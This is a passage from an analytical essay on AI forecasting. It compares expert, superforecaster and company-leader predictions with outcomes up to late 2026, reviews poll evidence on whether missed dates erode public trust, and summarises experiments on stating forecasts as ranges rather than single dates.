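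Other forecasters were also surprised, though less so. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in 2025, gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Their question was easier because it allowed help from people. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving more than an 81% chance and another quarter less than 30%. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

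The forecasting site Metaculus asked about the same event under stricter rules in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. In mid-2026 its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. Journals can take years to referee a long proof, so the official date could fall well after everyone has accepted the mathematics. In November 2025, 230 forecasters put the chance at 38% on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), which sets no date.

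These late forecasts matter because people were treating the event as a warning sign. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago sceptical computer scientists, himself included, would say there was no need to worry about AI taking over until it began solving major problems, "even the Clay Millennium Problems". Someone who accepted that test and then read that researchers expected such a result in 2054 would have thought they had a generation to prepare. Aaronson also complains that people who set such tests tend to replace them with harder ones once AI passes them.

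### Why researchers might have been late

AI researchers know AI, but few of them study forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out. In their 2023 survey, only 7.6% of those asked said they had given a great deal of thought to when machines would match people at everything. Neither years in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference to the forecasts.

Respondents may also have expected slightly slower progress than the profession as a whole. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to match people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did, and they were less likely to respond. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The survey's lead author, Katja Grace, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that correcting for the lower response from Asian-educated researchers would make AI look nearer and riskier.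 The correction would be too small to explain much of a 28-year error, though, because they responded at 84% of the average rate, and a shortfall that small hardly moves a median.

Grace also defends the survey against a different complaint, that people worried about AI were more likely to fill it in. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, about 15% of those contacted replied, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. These are good reasons to think the results represent what AI researchers believe, but they don't show whether those beliefs are accurate. Grace acknowledges this and wants people to treat the forecasts as rough estimates and not act on the exact numbers.

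Todd's explanation of his own errors may also apply to many of the researchers. At the start of 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or return to the earlier, slower rate. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, but progress continued at the faster rate. He had also made the mistake of thinking about benchmark scores in percentage points. If AI improves steadily on a logarithmic scale, a model that has gone from 2% to 4% should be expected to double its score again, and a model at 10% should be expected to reach 20%, not 12%.

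### The panel's forecasts so far

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) partly to replace vague claims with ones people could check. In spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters gave a median year of 2047 for AGI, assuming it comes this century, close to the experts' 2050.

Nobody can score these dates yet. They are also dates for when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system appears. If panellists raise their standards as AI improves, as Aaronson's sceptics do, they could agree years late.

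The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, the scenario closest to what company leaders describe. But the question had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. The two can differ widely, because a panellist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" sees no chance that a majority will. The institute changed the wording in its report after readers pointed this out.

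The short-range forecasts are easier to check. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and published a comparison of its forecasts, and some others, with the results in October 2026. The forecasts in this table are medians unless stated otherwise.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
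| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% reliability | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The forecasts for both benchmarks missed by a lot. FrontierMath problems resemble ones that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. In 2025 only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% on them by 2030, and the public's median forecast was 50%. AI passed that score more than three years early.

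The experts' forecasts of task length seem inconsistent. When the institute surveyed the panel in late April and early May 2026, the best result on METR's test was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies that the length would double about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But when asked directly about eight hours, the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037.

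These medians come from separate questions, and a forecaster can reasonably allow for progress slowing. Still, going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight in 2030 would mean doubling only about once every three years. The panellists seem to have followed the trend for eight months and then returned to a general sense that big things take a long time. If so, their medians for distant events, including AGI, the most distant on the questionnaire, would be later than their near-term forecasts imply.

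The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it appears. Murphy and colleagues explain that when they first asked about work done with AI, they showed respondents a starting figure of 2% of working hours, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied that the share had already been about 4.1% in November 2024. Forecasters who said 4% by the end of 2025 were therefore predicting that the share would double. If the 5.7% that Todd cites is measured the same way, it grew by about 40%. The forecast was too low because the starting point was too low, even though growth was slower than people had expected.

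The panel's forecasts have been shifting towards faster progress. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed.

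### What the company leaders said

According to Murphy and colleagues, AI company leaders have mostly predicted that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029. Most of those dates are still in the future. The dates for several of the leaders' smaller predictions have passed, and judging those predictions depends heavily on their exact wording.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months, which meant between June and September 2025. He said it might be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months. He didn't say whose code he meant, but in that setting most listeners would have taken him to mean software in general.

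Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted in March 2024 that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human next year".

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions about AI, marked all three as missed in its issue of 4 September 2026. This seems fair to Amodei, and even lenient, because the site labels his forecast as one for the end of 2025. Musk's claim is harder to grade because there is no agreed test of being smarter than any human. But no AI available in December 2025 could do everything a capable person can, and Musk had not defined the claim more narrowly.

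Altman's statement is the least clear. Read literally, "may see" is compatible with any outcome. Readers probably took it as a prediction that agents would make a visible difference to companies' output, and that prediction mostly failed, although programmers were using agents by then. The site rewrote the sentence as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", dropping the "may", and counted the result against him. A hedge of this kind protects the speaker from criticism by careful readers but doesn't keep the public from getting the wrong impression.

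The fourth statement was a goal. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He was unusually candid in saying the company might "totally fail" to reach this goal, but he described the hardware, hundreds of thousands of chips, more clearly than the job. An intern might only run the experiments it is given, or it might work on a question alone for a month and come back with a finding.

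There is some indirect evidence about whether OpenAI met its goal. In the company poll that Tadepalli cites, the median researcher valued access to the newest models as much as 40% of the team's staff. Models that valuable are more useful than an intern, at least as tools, but the poll doesn't show that they can work alone on a project, which is what the word "automated" suggests. OpenAI probably met the goal for usefulness, but it is hard to say whether it did for independence, because it had not described what would count.

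### The defence, and the charge of hype

Amodei defended his forecast in October 2025 by saying that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. This is believable, since Anthropic's engineers were among the first and heaviest users of its coding tools. But people had heard a forecast about code in general, which results at those companies can't confirm.

The defence does suggest how an honest forecaster could give dates that are too early. Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else and work among people who use them enthusiastically. They may be roughly right about when something becomes possible, but forget how long the rest of the economy takes to catch up. Respondents to the researcher survey are told to consider when something is feasible and ignore adoption, whereas company leaders seldom say which of the two they mean.

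Critics offer a simpler explanation, that early dates are good for business. Anthropic sells AI that writes code, OpenAI sells agents, and a company that seems to be a year or two from AGI can raise money on better terms. Todd says many people accused his March 2025 article on AGI by 2030 of buying into this hype. The commercial motive is real, and it would make predicted dates too early, which is how they have erred. This could happen without anyone lying if the people who start such companies are optimists.

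But people can't judge how wrong a date is from the motive behind it. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Within about 15 months AI had solved hundreds of open problems. People who dismissed the forecast because of who made it were more wrong than people who believed it.

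Academics have made premature forecasts too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who was then best known as an academic, though he also worked for Google, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss and cites figures showing that the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 to 36,024. It judged the forecast by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, but Hinton's claim was that AI would do the job better. He was probably wrong about that in 2021 as well, but the number of radiologists can't settle that question, because hospitals may keep hiring them long after software can read scans as well as they can.

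The website's score, one hit out of five settled forecasts, is weak evidence of how often AI forecasters are right. The site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and six of its eleven were still open on the date of that issue. Forecasts with early dates also come due sooner, so a new scoreboard will show more forecasts that were too early than too late, even if both errors are equally common.

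The website's yes-or-no verdict leaves out the forecaster's probability, even for its single hit. The website credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with predicting that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In a public disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano put it at 8%. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth, but he had not said that it would happen.

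### Testing Todd's verdict

Todd concluded from his October 2026 scoring that almost everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that anyone who had assumed the leaders' six-month promises would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

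The first part of the verdict holds up for mathematics, programming benchmarks and company revenue. But Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. A model that improves at reasoning will also gain on FrontierMath, programming tests and famous open problems at once, so three forecasts that were too slow may reflect a single mistake. Todd's 18 months also happened to be a period of unusually fast progress, and the same exercise in a slower period might have favored the cautious forecasters.

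Todd has an interest in the result, since his own article had argued for early AGI. But he reports his errors, and most came from being too cautious. Of the formal forecasts he scored, three had outcomes within his intervals and two were much too slow. The only one that might turn out too high was his median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026. He also lists *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

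The second part, about the leaders, rests on less. Applying his rule to the four statements shows how much is still undecided:

| Statement | Original date | Date if it takes up to three times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 at the latest | September 2026 |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | End of 2027 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Mid-2029 |
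| OpenAI: AI research intern | September 2026 | Mid-2028 |

Only Amodei's extended date has passed. By his own account, his claim had come true at Anthropic by then. AI Forecast Ledger graded the original date, so its verdict doesn't show whether the claim has come true for programmers in general. For the other three, "slightly too fast" is a reasonable guess about the next few years, given how quickly AI has been improving, but Musk's forecast could miss by three and a half years and still satisfy the rule.

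The rule also gives distant dates much more slack than near ones. Eighteen months instead of six is still a short wait, but Hassabis's two to three years for AGI, stretched the same way, would become a wide interval from late 2028 to late 2035. All of that interval is earlier than the LEAP experts' median of 2050, although its second half is close to their 25% date of 2039.

Applying the researchers' error over mathematics to AGI would be just as risky. They expected a solution in about 30 years, and it took about two. An error of the same factor about AGI would shrink the panel's 24 years to under two. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and a model can practise on problems with known answers. Most of the jobs in LEAP's definition of AGI lack these advantages. The error is therefore a good reason to move a date of 2050 earlier, but it is a poor guide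 to how much earlier.

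## Whether missed dates have lowered public trust in AI forecasters

Company leaders have mostly predicted AI advances too early and researchers mostly too late, so the public has had reason to complain about both. The third premise of the argument against exact dates is that people notice these misses and blame the forecasters. The fourth is that they lose more trust over a missed exact date than over a missed interval. For AI, the evidence is one experiment on dates, many polls on related subjects, and the history of some predictions from the 1950s to the 1970s.

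### Telling people a date

Two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, ran the experiment closest to this question in March 2024, with 2,440 American adults. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics*, and UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the survey. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Depending on the group, they read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and said whether they supported policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

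The nearer dates generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of these policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, those people were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggest that it may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. (The university's article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but the abstract, which is the researchers' own wording, doesn't support that.)

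The credibility explanation is plausible, but the 2060 result is fragile. A significant effect in one group and none in the others doesn't mean the groups differ, and with three dates and several questions, one significant result could be due to chance. It is also odd that 2060 would make people worry about their own jobs, since someone who was 45 in 2024 will be 81 by then. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.16 standard deviations most of the time, so any extra worry caused by naming a nearer year was probably small.

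Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't test how credible people find expert forecasts and couldn't follow anyone's views over time, so they didn't measure how people react when a forecast date passes. Their experiment still gives a reason to doubt that a missed date does much damage to trust. If people already found "2026" far-fetched in March 2024, they had discounted it from the start, and a forecast that barely changed their expectations is unlikely to disappoint them much when it fails.

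### What the polls asked

Polls show that Americans distrust AI companies. In September 2026, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 24% had some or a lot, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, CBS News (2026) asked whether AI companies and developers were "trying to encourage AI's use" for four purposes. Of those asked, 78% said the companies and developers were doing so to give themselves more power, 78% to replace human workers, 71% to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% to make tasks easier. At least 49% therefore said yes to both power and science, which means that many people distrust the companies' motives without doubting that the technology will be useful.

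None of these questions mentions a forecast. Someone who thinks a chief executive wants power may disbelieve the executive's date for AGI, or may believe it and be frightened.

A better test is to ask the same question before and after some dates have passed. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in August 2024 and again in February 2026 how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Between the two polls, Amodei's date for AI writing 90% of code and Musk's date for AI smarter than any human both passed, and newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* forecast had slipped. The share with at least some confidence barely changed, from 32% to 33%, and the share with little or none stayed at 59%.

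Over the same period, the share of people with at least some confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI fell from 29% to 25%, even though the government had not been issuing dates for AGI. This makes it harder to blame missed dates for the general distrust.

Pew's figures can't rule out a small effect, though. Each poll has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a change of about two points would be indistinguishable from chance. If one adult in ten had heard one of those dates and knew it had been missed, and a fifth of those people lost confidence as a result, the overall share with confidence would fall by two points. Confidence in the companies was also low to begin with, and people can trust a company to build AI responsibly while ignoring its chief executive's predictions.

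Comparing different polls is even less useful, because wording alone can change the results. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in spring 2025, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI *responsibly* in an Ipsos poll, while 44% trusted it to regulate AI *effectively* in a Pew poll. The polls differed in other ways too, but a 13-point gap between such similar questions would hide any plausible effect of a missed date.

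### What else moves the answers

Attitudes to AI have become more negative in some polls, but there are many possible explanations besides forecasts, the largest of which is worry about jobs. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac University polls, and the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state, and 64% of people shared it.

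Frightening news about AI also affects trust. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Many people probably had these warnings in mind when they answered the question about company leaders. They may also have been thinking of lawsuits against the companies, the data centres that 65% of Americans in the March poll did not want in their community, or the president's handling of AI, which 67% disapproved of in October (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

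Partisan shifts also make it harder to tell whether missed dates have lowered trust. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence that AI would act in the public interest, and that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% by August 2026. Missed dates could have contributed to that anger, but no one asked respondents why they were angry.

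Missed dates don't explain the timing especially well either. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and that nearly eight in ten expect it to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. If people were reacting to AI falling short of forecasts, they would have little reason to expect it to take more jobs.

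Distrust of AI companies also predates most of the missed dates. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* describes surveys by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, in which only 23% of US adults in 2023 trusted AI companies to put safety ahead of profits. The dates that company leaders missed in 2025 can't have caused that distrust.

### Whether anyone has noticed

People can blame a forecaster for a premature date only if they think AI is behind schedule, and few people think it is. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast. That last share was no higher than 10% in any age, party, education or income group.

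These answers are about people's own expectations, and the 8% might include most of those who follow AI forecasts closely. A person can also think AI is moving faster than expected and still know that a particular chief executive was wrong. But a public that mostly feels AI has moved faster than it expected is unlikely to complain that experts exaggerated. If it blames forecasters for anything, it is more likely to be for not warning people in time.

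The public's own forecasts provide another test, because some of the dates have passed. In the 2023 Sentience Institute survey, the median estimate was that AI would have "general intelligence" in two years, or 2025, and reach human level in five. AI researchers surveyed that year had said 2047. Most specialists would therefore call the public's forecast premature.

Some respondents may not think they were wrong about 2025. In the same surveys, 20% said some AIs were already sentient and 10% said ChatGPT was. People who believe this could easily believe that AI also has general intelligence.

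The impatience predates 2023. *High-level machine intelligence*, from an earlier survey of Americans by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the public expected human-level AI much sooner than researchers did. The gap was too large for differences in definition to explain, and a July 2017 pilot survey that used the researchers' definition gave similar results.

Recent surveys that ask about specific, measurable changes have found the opposite. The AI Index reports that experts and the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed on only 9% of the forecasts about AI's capabilities. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. For example, the public expected AI to assist with 10% of working hours by 2030, while experts expected about 18%.

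People apparently give earlier dates when asked about an impressive label, such as "general intelligence", than when asked about a statistic, such as working hours. The question format may explain some of this, because people have to imagine a machine, perhaps one from a film, to answer the first question but can draw on their own workplace to answer the second. This makes it hard to know what date the public has in mind, and so whether it would notice a missed forecast.

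In one exception, the public gave a higher probability than the experts did that AI would solve a major mathematical problem. Such an event then happened decades before the researchers' median date. People who gave the higher probability would have some reason to think they knew more than the experts, though probably few remember their answers or follow mathematics.

Workers have also made forecasts about AI that can soon be checked. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that US workers, on average, put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. If they are right on average, about one in five will have lost a job to AI by then. If far fewer have, workers may blame whoever they think frightened them, which could be a forecaster but could just as easily be an employer,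 a newspaper or a relative.

### Crying wolf

One argument is that if AGI does not arrive by a forecast date, people will dismiss the next warning, which may be correct. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, people likewise ignore the boy when the wolf comes because his earlier warnings were false.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told *MIT Technology Review* in late 2025 that she was worried about the very short timelines some people in AI safety had given. She feared that if AGI didn't arrive in 2027, they would lose credibility, and so would people who cared about safety but had never given a short timeline. The concern is reasonable, since in Tenney's courtroom experiments a confident witness's mistake about one thing reduced people's belief in an unrelated statement. But Toner also worried that people would lose credibility because of somebody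 else's mistake, which the adviser and witness experiments don't test.

Warnings about AI can fail for reasons other than missed dates. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about human extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly something that keeps doubling will grow, and see nothing in the messages that connects with their own lives. These obstacles would remain even if every earlier forecast had been correct. People were mostly not acting on warnings about AI in 2025, so if they ignore them in 2028, that won't show that a missed date was responsible.

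The strength of the crying-wolf argument also depends on how people would have responded to a later date. A forecaster who expects AGI around 2031 but says "2045" to avoid embarrassment leads governments, schools and workers to think they have fourteen more years to prepare. If AGI comes in 2031, they will have planned for the wrong decade. Someone who prepares too early after hearing "2027" usually just wastes some effort.

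Predicting too late a date can also reduce trust. The Reserve Bank of Australia's failed date was too late, and its reputation suffered considerably. In AI, some specialists have already started to trust the cautious forecasters less. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* advises people who want to be conservative in their beliefs to put less weight on the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys than on trends in benchmarks and revenue. It argues that the experts surveyed may not have properly imagined the rapid scenario they were asked about, and may not have thought much about AI's effect on economic growth. It also doubts that they are experts in the way climate scientists are experts on warming. The essay doesn't rule out long timelines, since technical obstacles or political intervention could still delay AI.

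Most of the public will probably forgive a forecast that dates an event too late more easily than one that dates it too early, as with the cautious forecasts of Arctic ice loss, unless the error harms them. Someone who lost a job, retrained as a truck driver because a forecast said driving jobs were safe until 2050, and then lost that job too would remember who made the forecast.

Both arguments assume that people remember who said what. The polls give little sign of this, although journalists and political opponents can remind them.

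### The first wave of missed dates

AI researchers have missed forecast dates before. In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon and another founder, Marvin Minsky, later made broader predictions.

| Forecast | Date it implied | What happened |
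|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not yet |
| Minsky, 1967: within a generation, the problem of creating AI will be substantially solved | Around the 1990s | Not by then |
| Minsky, 1970, as quoted in *Life* magazine: a machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Not by then |

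Minsky later disputed the *Life* quotation, the most exact of the four and the one people most like to repeat. A date can damage a forecaster who never gave it, as happened to Kokotajlo with 2034.

Government funders did lose confidence in AI research. In 1954 the leaders of a famous machine translation demonstration suggested the technology might be practical within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising US agencies reported that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of its American funding then stopped. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council in 1973 and complained that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The council cut its support, leaving AI research at only a few universities.

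Lighthill also noted, with obvious disbelief, that respected scientists had written of an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and of machines surpassing people by 2000. As with the Himalayan glaciers, the criticism came long before the dates had arrived.

In 1974, DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, cancelled a grant of about $3 million a year for speech understanding at Carnegie Mellon University. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled that researchers had promised the agency too much and, unable to admit it, promised still more in their next proposal. But DARPA was also under pressure from Congress, which had passed a law in 1969 requiring defence research to have a direct military purpose. That requirement would have limited funding for general AI research even if Simon and Minsky had never named a date.

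This history is some evidence that premature promises can make a field lose its funding, but it isn't evidence about the public. Funders had reason to keep track because they had paid for the work, employed experts to check it and had to decide each year whether to continue. Most citizens had no such reason, and no known poll from the time asked whether they trusted AI researchers less. It is also unclear whether exact dates were to blame, since Lighthill's main complaint was that the promised results hadn't appeared, and forecasting a range of dates wouldn't have changed that.

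The forecasters themselves did fairly well. Simon and Newell received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, eight years after their chess date passed, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Their colleagues evidently judged them by their research. Funders also returned in the early 1980s, when companies and governments put large sums into a new kind of AI program, but they withdrew again later in the decade. Investors and legislators, the nearest equivalents of those funders today, may be a better place to look for the effects of a missed AGI date than a poll of the general public.

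### The experiment that would settle it

A proper test of whether missed forecasts lower trust needs a forecast that comes due while researchers can still contact the people who heard it. AGI forecasts take too long to come due, but AI forecasters also predict benchmark scores, company revenues and the length of tasks AI can complete, and these predictions can be checked within months.

Researchers could start with forecasters who have published a full probability distribution for each event. They would randomly assign participants to see the median date on its own, the 80% interval, or no forecast. Participants who saw a forecast would rate how much they believed it and, separately, how competent and how honest they thought the forecaster was. The rest would rate the same forecasters from a short biography, so that researchers could subtract any general change in attitudes to AI.

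After the event, or after its date had passed, the researchers would ask participants what they remembered, before telling them anything. They would then ask for the ratings again. This would test the third premise, because any fall in trust at this point would come from people who had noticed the miss by themselves. Next, participants would read a short news report of what had happened and give their ratings a final time. The fourth premise is about the difference between two falls:

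extra loss from an exact date = fall in trust after a missed date − fall in trust after the same miss with an interval

If exact dates and intervals lower trust by about the same amount, exact dates do no special harm. Finally, participants would read a new warning from the same forecaster and say whether they would act on it. If the crying-wolf argument is right, people who saw the exact date fail would be less willing to act than people who saw the interval.

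Researchers can't control which forecasts will fail, but with enough forecasts, some will be too early, some too late and some about right. For each forecast, participants would still have seen either the date or the interval at random. The study should also include company heads and academics.

The sample would have to be large. The gap in Batteux and colleagues' vaccine experiment was 0.34 standard deviations, but people care less about a benchmark than about a vaccine in a pandemic, so half that size is a more sensible guess. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.17 standard deviations requires about 540 people in each group. Two formats and three outcomes make six groups, so about 3,300 people would have to finish, which means recruiting nearly 5,000 if a third drop out. Comparing company heads with academics at the same precision would double these numbers.

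This design would still have a weakness, because missing a benchmark score by three months is not a very interesting failure. A second study could follow the dates that people have heard of. Before the end of 2027, it would ask a large panel whether they had heard any prediction of when AI would match or surpass people, who made it and how far they trusted that person. It would ask them again in 2028 and every year or two after that. The results would be harder to interpret because the dates would not be randomly assigned, but they would at least show how many people had a date in mind.

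Menon and Zhang's experiment could be extended to test whether a missed date lowers trust. They randomly assigned participants to read that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and 2026 is about to end. If the researchers can still reach the participants in January, they could ask how much they trust AI experts and compare the 2026 group with the others. Most participants will have forgotten a paragraph they read almost three years earlier, though, so finding no difference would not show that missing a widely reported date does not lower trust.

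## Intervals and headline dates compared

In experiments with more than 45,000 participants, psychologists have measured what people lose by admitting uncertainty. The results bear on the fifth premise of the argument against exact dates, that forecasters can give intervals without a greater loss elsewhere. People might trust a forecaster less as soon as they hear an interval, long before anyone knows the outcome. The interval might also be too wide to help anyone plan.

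### What a range costs before anyone knows the outcome

The basic design comes from five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, here 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and the rest read instead that the estimate was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the report's writers.

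*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) compared the same formats among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%.

| Average rating out of 7 | Figure alone | Figure and range | Figure and vague caveat |
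|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| van der Bles and colleagues, trust in the source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |
| Kerr and colleagues, trust in the number | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| Kerr and colleagues, trust in the source | 4.67 | 4.61 | 4.55 |

The range did not significantly lower trust in the source in either study. It lowered trust in the number across the 12 countries, but by just 0.15 points, a drop Kerr and colleagues could detect only because they had pooled so many people. In each study, the vague caveat lowered trust in both the number and the source. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their first four experiments, the caveat reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for the range.

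A forecaster who says "2030, but it could be sooner or later" is therefore using the least trusted of the three formats, and listeners still don't know whether the date could be off by two years or forty. People who read a figure with a smaller hedge, such as "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", thought it no more uncertain than people who read the number alone, so "around 2030" probably sounds much like "2030".

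Most of these figures describe present quantities that somebody could in theory count. Kerr and colleagues also tested a forecast, in a second study of 2,309 British adults in May 2020. Some read that COVID-19 deaths had averaged 555 a day in the past week, and others read that they would average 591 a day in the coming week, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The results were much the same for both. Neither the range nor the caveat changed trust in the source, and only the caveat lowered trust in the number. The forecast looked only a week ahead, but the top of its range was almost three times the bottom.

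A range raised trust in Howe's sea-level experiment, but Kerr and colleagues never found that effect. They cite an experiment in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists. Ranges probably have almost no effect on trust, perhaps slightly positive in some settings and slightly negative in others.

In October 2019, van der Bles and colleagues tested the formats in a live BBC News article. Readers saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, as an estimated 3.9%, or as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The 1,531 who answered questions trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist equally in all three versions. Those who saw the range rated the figure as less certain, so they had noticed it. But these readers already thought well of the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness 5.28 out of 7, and the head of an AI company can't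 rely on that much goodwill.

Another of the experiments used immigration figures to test whether stating uncertainty reduces trust more on a contested subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but stating the uncertainty had about the same effect on them as on everyone else. This is some evidence against the hypothesis of Dries and colleagues that people react differently to uncertainty depending on whether the evidence fits their beliefs.

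A range cannot convey all the uncertainty in an AI forecast, because the evidence is thin and experts disagree about it. Disclosing this kind of uncertainty can reduce trust. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies with 6,489 people in the UK, who were told what share of people testing positive for COVID-19 would die. Participants who were also told that the evidence behind the figure was of low or uncertain quality trusted the information less and used it less in decisions. Giving a reason, such as disagreement between experts, made no difference. Saying that the evidence was of high quality brought no significant gain.

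Listeners should rely less on weak evidence, so this result isn't bad for them. But it gives forecasters a reason to publish a neat interval and say little about how they arrived at it.

### Whether people follow advice that comes with a range

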